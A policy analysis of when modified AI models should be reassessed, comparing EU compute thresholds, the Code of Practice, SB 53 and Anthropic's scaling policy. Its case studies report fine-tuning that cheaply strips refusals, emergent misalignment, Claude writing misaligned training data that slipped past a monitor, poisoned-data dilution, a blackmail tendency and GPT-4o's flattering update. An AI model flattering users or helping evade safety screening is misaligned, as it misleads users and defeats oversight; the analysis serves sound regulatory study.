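Here ε is the highest acceptable failure rate and δ is the accepted chance of approving a recipe that exceeds it. With both at 10%, a recipe needs 22 runs without a failure, because a recipe that failed 10% of the time would have a 9.8% chance (0.9^22) of passing all 22. It needs 59 runs with both at 5%, and 459 with both at 1%. At the 10% setting, only nine of the 36 recipes passed after 59 runs. Three more failed in three to five runs each, which was too many to approve them but too few to reject them.

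The method is affordable for small changes. All 59 runs took less than seven minutes for the smallest model and about 2.6 hours for the largest. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example, a fine-tune on a billion tokens cost about $500, so 22 runs would cost about $11,000. But 22 runs of a modification large enough to reach the one-third threshold would cost more than $50 million.

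Changing the training data caused a bigger problem. One recipe, based on the small model BERT-base, had no failures in 59 runs on the original task. When Choi and colleagues applied the same procedure to made-up statements in dialogue, it failed in 20 of 29 runs. They adapted four recipes to two new tasks each, and all eight resulting recipes failed at least 17% of the time. They therefore treat any change of training data as a new recipe that needs its own runs.

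This supports Pacchiardi and colleagues' doubts. The X-ray manufacturer could test its current recipe many times, but next quarter's X-rays would make it a new recipe. Running the new recipe 22 times each quarter before choosing a version to release would give the manufacturer good evidence about that update, but would not show in advance that later updates would be safe. A fine-tuning service with thousands of customers would have the same problem with each customer's data.

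Choi and colleagues measured accuracy on narrow tasks, and they warn against treating a pass as a safety certificate. A developer could apply the method to safety by counting a run as a failure if the model refused fewer than, say, 98% of dangerous requests. A failure rate of up to 10% would be far too high if each run's model went straight to a customer, so the developer would need a stricter setting or a test of every model before release. Outsiders cannot confirm that the developer counted every run.

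### What CERRE proposes

In June 2026, while the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, CERRE made proposals for clarifying the EU test. It suggests that a change is likely to affect compliance if it does one of the following:

- adds functions that create new or greater risks
- significantly changes how well the system does its job
- significantly changes qualities such as bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret its answers

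CERRE also wants the guidelines to distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation that uses it. The last group includes changes in who supervises the system, which every compute threshold and most tests of the model would miss. Lists of example changes that do and don't trigger a new assessment would help engineers apply the rules. CERRE takes this idea from EU guidance on medical software and from draft cybersecurity guidance, where one criterion is whether an update allows new kinds of attack or makes known ones more likely or more damaging.

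CERRE argues that routine updates should normally stay exempt because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. It suggests periodically checking whether small updates add up to a substantial modification, so that a long series of them doesn't escape assessment, but says regulators should weigh this against the extra burden. The check would bring the EU closer to the FDA's practice of comparing each change with the last cleared version. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. They would benefit from an exemption for routine updates, but the paper presents its views as the author's own.

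CERRE is concerned that a company that modifies someone else's system does not appear to have a direct duty to tell the original provider. The original provider must help whoever becomes the new provider of a high-risk system, but CERRE found the extent of that help unclear. The July 2026 amendment has since specified that it includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. Without that help, a modifier can't easily tell which findings its change has undermined. But the original provider does not have to provide it if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

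CERRE has no complete answer for general-purpose systems that act on their own. An agent that a company uses for office work might start ranking job applicants as one step in a larger task, although nobody chose to use it for recruitment. CERRE asks the AI Office to clarify who would be responsible.

### California's "substantially modified"

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses similar wording for the most advanced models. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

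SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain, in the safety frameworks they publish, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Developers can therefore adapt the test to their own models, and outsiders can compare a developer's decisions with its stated criteria. But each developer sets its own threshold, which could be based on compute, test results or the effect on earlier findings, so two companies could make the same change to similar models and only one might have to publish a new report.

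## Regular review, developer judgement and staged checks

SB 53 leaves each large developer to decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its own rules for this since 2023. It began with numerical thresholds and now relies mainly on regular reviews and judgement.

The case for this approach is that it can catch changes the other triggers miss. Measuring compute won't detect that a model has been given a browser, and a before-and-after test reveals only the behaviour it tests for. A review at fixed intervals can pick up a change whatever caused it. Experienced staff can react to a warning sign that no rule mentions, and cheap tests after each update can show which updates need an expensive assessment. The drawback is that this approach leaves more of the decisions to the company that would pay for a reassessment.

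### Anthropic's thresholds in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a procedure with two stages. Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if either of these was true:

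- its results on automated tests in risky areas had improved by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither condition applied. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

Effective compute combines training compute with improvements in training methods. Increasing a model's effective compute by a factor of K improves its results as much as multiplying its original training compute by K would. If a developer doubles training compute and better methods make each operation twice as useful, effective compute quadruples, but the change would count as only a doubling under a rule based on raw compute. Effective compute is close to Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain.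 Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, using data relevant to dangerous abilities, such as code and science, but called the method an open research question.

The six-month limit covered gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding, which effective compute did not capture. Anthropic had no good way to measure these gains, so it counted calendar time instead. Time is a crude proxy, since a team can improve a model a lot or very little in six months.

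A comprehensive assessment had to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and test whether the model had the skills to help them do so. Testers used versions without safety training, because that training can hide a model's abilities. They also considered the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below a dangerous capability level, it had to act as though the model had reached that level and strengthen its safeguards.

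The interval between assessments was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it once finished an evaluation three days late, and that it lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, and such omissions can make a model look less capable than it is. A shorter interval therefore doesn't guarantee a better chance of finding a problem.

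### Risk reports and "significantly more capable"

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report. Internal models matter because employees, and increasingly AI agents, use them for research before anyone outside the company can. The risks are that a model with access to important systems might sabotage them, and that AI might greatly accelerate research.

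Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater sabotage or research risks than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
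|---|---|---|
| Regular review | After six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements | Risk report every three to six months |
| Trigger between reviews | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or the officer's decision | "Significantly more capable", or significantly greater risk for an internal model |
| Reference version | Last model to have had a comprehensive assessment | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in public |
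| Immediate result | Comprehensive assessment | Published analysis of the model's risks |

The new reference version could let small capability gains accumulate, because Anthropic counts the system card it publishes with a new model as a public analysis. Each model might then be only slightly more capable than the last one analysed, and the regular risk reports would be the main protection against gradual change.

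Each of those reports describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a modified model released just after that date may not be covered until the next report, almost seven months later. Anthropic introduced this gap of up to 30 days in Version 3.4 because it wants the reports to be more thorough than system cards, and last-minute changes made that difficult.

Reviewing many models together also means giving some of them little space. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misaligned models starts on page 17, but the part on models other than Mythos 5 and one called "Model 2" takes up only about a page, starting on page 75. This is reasonable if the other models are less capable or closely resemble those two, but a reader interested in one modified version may not learn much about it. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities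 and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", and a sudden change is hard to catch in time with a review every few months.

A fixed review interval also protects less when progress speeds up. In Version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, models would take about seven and a half months to reach the old fourfold threshold, so the old six-month limit would usually have come first. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and models would reach the threshold in less than four months. Effective compute would then grow ninefold between six-monthly reviews, instead of threefold. These figures are illustrative, but they are a reason to use a measure of capability alongside the fixed interval, or to shorten the interval as progress accelerates.

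### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its main explanation for changing this is that one company cannot control the risk from the whole industry. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, the world could become less safe. It therefore now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

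Williams and Freund describe another reason, which bears more directly on triggers. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, which gave the company an incentive not to reach that finding. A risk report has no such automatic consequence, so its writers have less reason to play down a danger.

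The old thresholds had also become harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its most capable future models, instead of relying only on those assessments.

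These reasons support more candid reporting and more flexible safeguards, but they don't show that a fourfold increase in effective compute was a bad trigger for an assessment. Anthropic could have kept that trigger and still dropped the automatic consequences.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticises the removal of the effective-compute checkpoints. Thezvi argues that three to six months is a long time when new models appear every two months, and that the policy doesn't require a completed review before a release. The policy relies on "strong arguments" for safety, and Anthropic decides whether its own arguments are strong. However, thezvi found the schedule much easier to accept after learning that Anthropic would also compare each significantly more capable model with its previous analyses.

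Williams and Freund are more positive overall. They think being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company would probably break, and they welcome the inclusion of internal models. But they too object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an independent safety researcher would consider important. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has also been able to request one.

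Anthropic must also meet legal requirements that go further than this policy, and it uses separate documents to do so. A developer whose own policy is loose can still face a stricter rule in the EU.

### Acting on an expected change

Judgement can also lead a company to act before test results would require it to. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. It considers this threshold met if it observes "or expects" progress at double the earlier rate and AI is plausibly a substantial cause.

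On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

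A trigger based only on test results from existing models would not have been met. Anthropic's judgement may therefore have given an earlier warning, but outsiders cannot easily check an expectation about future models.

The consequences are also harder to work out than with a fixed number. Under Version 3.4, a model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed this threshold, and a heavily redacted report on such a model needs outside review. The policy does not make clear whether that requirement applies when the company has met the threshold but has not found that any particular model has crossed it.

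### Other developers' thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also first based their triggers on multiples of effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, a developer would run six evaluations if it tested at every doubling, three at every fourfold increase, and two at every sixfold increase.

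Both companies moved to more general wording in 2025. OpenAI's revised framework covered updates that made a model unexpectedly more capable, and changes to a model's release that meant earlier findings no longer reasonably applied. Google DeepMind said it would evaluate its most powerful models regularly, along with any that showed an exceptional increase in capability. Such a rule is easier to adapt to new techniques than one based on a multiple of compute, but an outsider can't easily tell when a company has broken it.

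Numerical triggers still appear in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the evaluation organisation METR based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. The template's imaginary developer runs light tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of fine-tuning, and before giving the model new tools or letting more teams use it. The developer also tests the model before relying on it for important internal work. METR does not present these triggers as its own recommendations, and leaves a blank where a real developer would justify its choice of trigger points.

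### The Code of Practice procedure

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines light checks, judgement and a deadline in one procedure. The trigger points for light checks can depend on time, training compute, inference compute, stage of development, user access or affordances. The checks don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluations. Developers must justify their trigger points in a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of it.

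Developers also monitor their models after release and track serious incidents. What they find can lead to a broader or full assessment, just as worrying results from a light check can.

A full assessment becomes mandatory when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risk. The Code gives five examples:

- A condition that the developer had said would invalidate those reasons has come about.
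- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will do so.
- People have started using the model in materially different ways or building it into different systems, or will do so.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

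The first example requires developers to set their own triggers before releasing a model, by describing the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. A company might write that its argument depends on the model being unable to complete a certain hacking task. If a later version completes it, the company can't easily claim that nothing important has changed. This works only if the company chose conditions it can check.

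The last two examples can trigger a reassessment even if nobody has modified the model. Another company's model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, or researchers might discover that a standard test had badly underestimated what models can do. Either event would make the earlier findings less reliable, but neither would set off a trigger based only on modifications.

The deadline for the new assessment depends on what triggered it. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the full assessment and update its report before making the change available in the EU. For anything it discovers later, it has a "reasonable amount of time". If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 working days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay explaining why the risks are acceptable. This extension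 applies to the report, so the developer must still complete the assessment before releasing the change.

The Code also requires each developer to carry out a full assessment of its most capable models and send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The developer doesn't need to do so for a model if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

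This rule therefore does not require regular review of a developer's smaller or older models, or of a leading model that has not changed. For those models, the Code relies on the developer to notice new evidence. A smaller model that someone fine-tunes for biology might need a review more than the developer's newest general model, but only the "materially undermined" test would require a review of the smaller model.

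The Code's main advantage over Anthropic's policy is that it links the assessment to the release of a deliberate change. Its main weakness is that much depends on the word "materially", which developers usually interpret for themselves. But the AI Office can compare their conclusions with the reasons and conditions they wrote down earlier, which is harder with an unwritten judgement.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

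Many changes leave a model no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed. The Code reduces some duties for such models by letting developers compare them with a "safe reference model". A reference model must normally have had a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the report. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

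A model placed on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as a reference without a full assessment, provided it meets the other two conditions. This makes "safe reference model" a slightly misleading name, since a model might qualify because it is old and has caused no known problem, rather than because anyone has carefully assessed it.

The developer must then show three things about the new model, for each risk where it wants to rely on the comparison:

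1. It can foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on suitable light benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. It knows of no other difference, for example in tools, propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

Suppose a company compresses an assessed model, and the new version scores slightly lower on every benchmark. This meets the second condition, but the company still has to consider whether compression has weakened the model's refusals. If it also plans to publish the compressed version for people to run on laptops, it has to consider whether criminals could now use the model without supervision. Either problem could disqualify the model despite its lower scores.

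The third condition has a weak point because it refers only to differences the developer knows about. A developer that tests capabilities but not refusals may not know that the model's refusals have changed. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a wide safety margin to allow for missing information and measurement errors.

The relief is also limited, because the Code does not exempt qualifying models from a full assessment before they go on the market or after something materially undermines the earlier findings. A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model qualifies for every identified risk. It also need not publish summaries of the model report or give outside evaluators the free access that the Code otherwise requires. For a close copy of an assessed model, reusing parts of the earlier assessment may save more work than these exemptions do.

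### What a light check can save

The earlier invented example of 1,000 modified models shows why staged checks are attractive once costs are added. Twenty of the modifications were risky, and the quick test caught 18 of them and wrongly flagged 49 harmless ones. Suppose the quick test costs 1 unit, while a full assessment costs 50 and always recognises a risky modification. A compute threshold costs almost nothing to apply and selects ten modifications for a full assessment, two of them risky.

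If developers run the light test on every modification, they use 1,000 units on light tests and another 3,350 on the 67 full assessments that follow. The table compares this with the alternatives, including a worse light test that misses half the risky modifications.

| Approach | Full assessments | Total cost | Risky modifications caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment of everything | 1,000 | 50,000 | 20 |
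| Compute threshold | 10 | 500 | 2 |
| Light test that catches 18 | 67 | 4,350 | 18 |
| Light test that catches 10 | 59 | 3,950 | 10 |

The better light test finds 90% of the risky modifications for less than 9% of the cost of assessing everything. The compute threshold costs much less in total and about the same per risky modification caught (250 units, compared with 242 for the light test), but it misses 18 risky modifications. Compute may still be useful as a first filter for deciding which models need any checks at all, as Heim and Koessler propose.

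When the light test misses half the risky modifications, developers carry out eight fewer full assessments, which lowers the total cost by only 400 units. The number of risky modifications that go undetected rises from two to ten. A developer looking at its budget would see a small saving and might not realise that the test had become much worse. The number of models flagged would be little help, since it falls only from 67 to 59.

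In this example, assessing every modification would cost 45,650 units more than using the better light test and would catch two more risky modifications, at about 22,800 units each. Compared with the worse test, which missed ten, the extra cost would be about 4,600 units for each one caught. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm a missed modification could do. It would clearly not be worth it for a chatbot that occasionally gives bad cooking advice, but it could be sensible if one missed modification might help someone cause a pandemic.

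Developers can check the light test by fully assessing a random sample of the models it cleared. Assessing 50 of them would take 2,500 units and give about a 10% chance of finding a risky modification that the better test had missed, or about a 42% chance with the worse test. A single sample would often find nothing even if the test was poor, so regular samples would be more informative. Developers could also improve their chances by choosing more of the models whose light-test results were close to the limit.

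## Which risky changes each trigger misses

In the example of 1,000 modifications, a compute threshold caught only two of the 20 risky ones. That figure was invented, and the real one depends on whether larger changes tend to add more risk. The Commission expects modifications above its one-third threshold to be the significant ones, but Pacchiardi and colleagues think the amount of work poorly predicts how a model will behave afterwards. Experiments and product releases since 2023 provide some evidence, though researchers have studied small harmful changes far more than large harmless ones.

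### Small fine-tunes that weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiments, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small chat version of Meta's Llama 2, then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

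Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to nearly any harmful instruction, and it cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. Fine-tuning on ten different examples removed most of the models' refusals, though these contained nothing toxic and could easily have passed a content filter. Ordinary public datasets, which people use to make models more helpful, also weakened refusals, but less severely.

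These changes use a tiny fraction of the original training compute. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so even fine-tuning on a million tokens would be one two-millionth of the original training. Reaching the one-third threshold would take more than 600,000 times as much fine-tuning.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are old models, but other models have the same weakness. *SafeTune* (2026) reviews later studies in which harmless fine-tuning also made several families of downloadable models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Related research suggests that so little training can matter because safety training works mainly through a small set of adjustments to the parameters, which training for an unrelated task can overwrite.

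Fine-tuning's effect on safety varies a lot, even among models tuned for the same purpose. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to 15 models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. Three medical models from the same Llama family gave unsafe answers to 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%. Some of their developers may have started from Meta's pre-trained model, which lacks the Instruct model's safety training, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

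The worst of the three models is from the UltraMedical family. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical became consistently safer after medical training, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The two benchmarks test different things, so a developer who ran only one could reach the wrong conclusion. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) offers a better-matched comparison between two Qwen3 models and the medical versions built from them. In Japanese conversations about medical ethics, the smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 after medical training, and the larger one's fell from 6.40 to 4.85.

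Some small fine-tunes do no measurable harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports on four models trained for ordinary tasks. Only the smallest model became more harmful on average, two stayed about the same, and the fourth, which had already been fairly harmful, improved. The measurements are also noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that the safety scores depended on the data, the length of training, and even the random seed. A developer therefore can't tell from the amount of training which fine-tunes are dangerous.

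### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

A model can also pick up bad behaviour that is largely unrelated to its training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The Decoder reports that the fine-tuned model gave malicious or disturbing answers to about 20% of neutral, open-ended questions, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

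Models trained on 500 different examples showed little misalignment, while those trained on 6,000 showed a lot. But at 500 tokens each, even 6,000 examples come to only 3 million tokens. Training on either amount uses far less than a third of the original compute, so neither would trigger the one-third rule.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a much weaker effect. After 180 steps of training on insecure code, a model that had given no misaligned answers gave them 1.8% to 4.3% of the time, depending on the random seed. After 375 steps the range was 2.3% to 5.3%, so roughly doubling the training changed little, although the uncertainty is too large to rule out a moderate increase. A comparison dataset labelled "educational" led to at least as much misalignment as the insecure code. Betley and colleagues, by contrast, had found that asking for insecure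 code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, prevented misalignment.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. Training on a few good examples seemed to realign the misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, further training could make the models misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. This is a good reason to doubt any particular misalignment rate. It doesn't strengthen the case for a compute threshold, though, because a trait as minor as answer length can change the result without changing the compute much.

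The effect can also come from reinforcement learning, not just from fine-tuning on examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving incorrect information or vulnerable code. According to OpenAI, the misalignment was strongest in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

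*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers could train a model to behave badly only in the area its training data covered, but they had to add a special penalty to do it. A generally misaligned model fits the training data better and is less affected by small changes to its parameters. If that is right, developers can't assume that training on a narrow dataset will change a model's behavior only in the area the dataset covers.

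### Training data that passes screening

If compute is a poor guide, a regulator might instead require a full reassessment only when the training data seems harmful. Developers already screen data this way, but Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that the screen can fail. They told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

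The test deliberately favoured the attacker, who could see the monitor and try repeatedly. The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and the company never deployed the resulting models. The experiment shows that such data exists, but not that developers are likely to use it by accident.

Developers can also accidentally make a model more misaligned by adding clean training data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating that all came with an unusual instruction. It gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, about the same as without this training. When they added clean examples with an ordinary instruction, so that only 20% of the data was bad, the rate under the unusual instruction rose to 16%. They suggest that the clean examples taught the model to connect the bad behaviour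 with the unusual instruction.

A monitor that checked each dataset separately could miss the harm from combining the two, because neither does much damage alone. A before-and-after test could miss it too, because the misalignment rate did not change under an ordinary instruction.

Removing suspicious examples doesn't always help. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Another model had written the answers that Gemini learned from. Deleting some small sets of prompts did not remove the blackmail, but having a different model write the answers to those prompts did. A reviewer who read only the prompts would have had no reason to suspect them.

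### OpenAI's flattering update

The examples so far come from experiments, but a similar failure reached the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI later wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

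OpenAI had combined several changes that each seemed helpful, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company thought that together the changes had weakened its main training signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but none of the release tests measured flattery. Automated tests looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the automated tests and the trial, and released the update.

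OpenAI has not published how much compute the update used, but it was one of several routine updates to the same model, so it probably used little. In any case, the one-third rule exempts a provider's own updates. The update also didn't add a tool or a new type of input. Only the expert testers noticed the problem in advance, and they had no power to stop the release.

### Reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1

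A small share of compute can also greatly improve a model's abilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, released in January 2025, from the base version of its earlier model, V3, using reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering. DeepSeek later reported that the final training runs and data preparation took about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of the roughly 2.79 million that V3 had taken on the same type of chip. The share of FLOP was probably lower still, because chips perform fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they train on it.

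The chat version of V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest, and R1 scored 79.8%. R1 was also much better at competitive programming. A model that can solve long technical problems may be more useful for hacking or weapons research, even though these skills are not dangerous in themselves. Findings about V3 would therefore no longer be a safe basis for releasing R1.

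If another company had done this training, it would have needed more than six times as much compute to become the provider under the one-third rule. Even then it would not have had to assess systemic risk. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

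The 5% figure may not be typical for long. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A modifier who trained on that scale would easily cross the threshold. The one-third rule would therefore have missed the technique when it was new, and would start to catch it only as developers used more compute for it.

### A large change with little added danger

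The opposite error is harder to document, because few outsiders have used more than a third of a model's original compute to modify it. The Saudi Data and AI Authority probably did when it adapted Llama 2 to Arabic to create ALLaM. IBM, which offers the 13-billion-parameter version, says it was trained on 3 trillion tokens in total, including those used to train Llama 2. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the Arabic project added about 1 trillion, or half the original compute.

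ALLaM came out before the one-third rule, but the same project today would make the Saudi authority a provider if it placed the model on the EU market. Training on general Arabic and English text is unlikely to have taught the model much about pathogens or hacking, but only comparing its dangerous abilities before and after the training could confirm that.

Meta made Code Llama 70B by adding about the same amount of training, again half of the original, to the largest Llama 2 model. This training was mostly on code, and programming is much closer to hacking than Arabic is. A rule based on compute would treat the two projects the same.

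Most projects that adapt a model to another language are far smaller. For the Swallow project, researchers in Tokyo adapted Llama 2 to Japanese with about 100 billion tokens, or 5% of the number used to train the original. The one-third rule would therefore cause few false alarms of this kind, and they would create little extra work. Llama 2 is well below the systemic-risk threshold, so the Saudi authority would have had only the lighter duties, which don't include a safety assessment.

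Adding a language to a model can make it less safe. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) cites research in which models were less safe in languages with little training data, and in which harmless fine-tuning changed safety by different amounts in different languages. Someone who makes a model fluent in Arabic should check that it still refuses dangerous requests in Arabic, which takes much less work than a full reassessment.

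### The cases compared with the five families

The table shows which triggers would probably have required a full reassessment. The triggers are applied regardless of who did the training, because the compute rule would otherwise exempt OpenAI and DeepSeek. The second family of triggers is represented by capability profiles, its most developed version, and the third by a list of new inputs, tools and architectures.

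| Change | More than a third of compute | Capability profile | List of change types | Effect on earlier findings | Review and judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | No | Probably not | No | Yes, if someone retests refusals | Doubtful |
| Training on ordinary public datasets | No | Probably not | No | Yes, if someone retests refusals | Doubtful |
| Training on insecure code | No | Probably not | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
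| Harmful data that passed screening | Probably not | Probably not | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| GPT-4o's flattering update | Probably not | Probably not | No | Doubtful | Only after release |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Probably |
| ALLaM's Arabic training | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not |

Capability profiles would probably miss most of the harmful cases, because those changes mainly affected the models' propensities. Tests of behaviour would do better if they covered the behaviour that changed. A refusal test would catch the first two cases but not flattery. Even a test for general misalignment can be misleading if it produces a single figure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* shows that fine-tuned models can have the same overall rate of misalignment but misbehave in quite different ways.

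The list of change types misses any update that looks like ordinary training. It is much better at catching the addition of a browser or another tool, but no case in the table involves one. A longer list might help. Sun and colleagues describe Hacker and Holweg's proposal to treat minor fine-tuning and new system prompts as insubstantial changes, and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as a substantial one. GPT-4o's update would count as substantial under this proposal because it used ratings from people. But developers routinely train chat models on such feedback, so the rule would also catch many harmless updates.

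It is unclear whether that longer list would cover R1, because DeepSeek relied heavily on automatic checks of whether an answer was correct, which are not quite human or AI feedback. A list that included large increases in inference compute would probably cover it, since R1 writes out long chains of reasoning. A regulator could count Arabic as a new type of input, but doing so for every language would make the list very long.

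For earlier findings, the answers in the doubtful cells depend on what the developer wrote down. Most developers of leading models test whether their models refuse dangerous requests, so a drop in refusals clearly undermines a finding. Fewer would have recorded that their model doesn't flatter people or express hostility when asked an innocent question. Even a drop in refusals can be missed if the developer retests only when it suspects a problem, because nothing about an ordinary public dataset suggests that training on it will affect refusals.

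Regular review could catch all of these changes, but the original developer's reviews don't normally include models that outsiders have fine-tuned. Reviews can also come too late. GPT-4o's update was public for about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it, and a review every six months would probably have missed that period.

ALLaM might hardly differ from Llama 2 when tested in English, but it would do far better in Arabic. Either result could be right, depending on whether the regulator cares about what the model knows or about who can use it.

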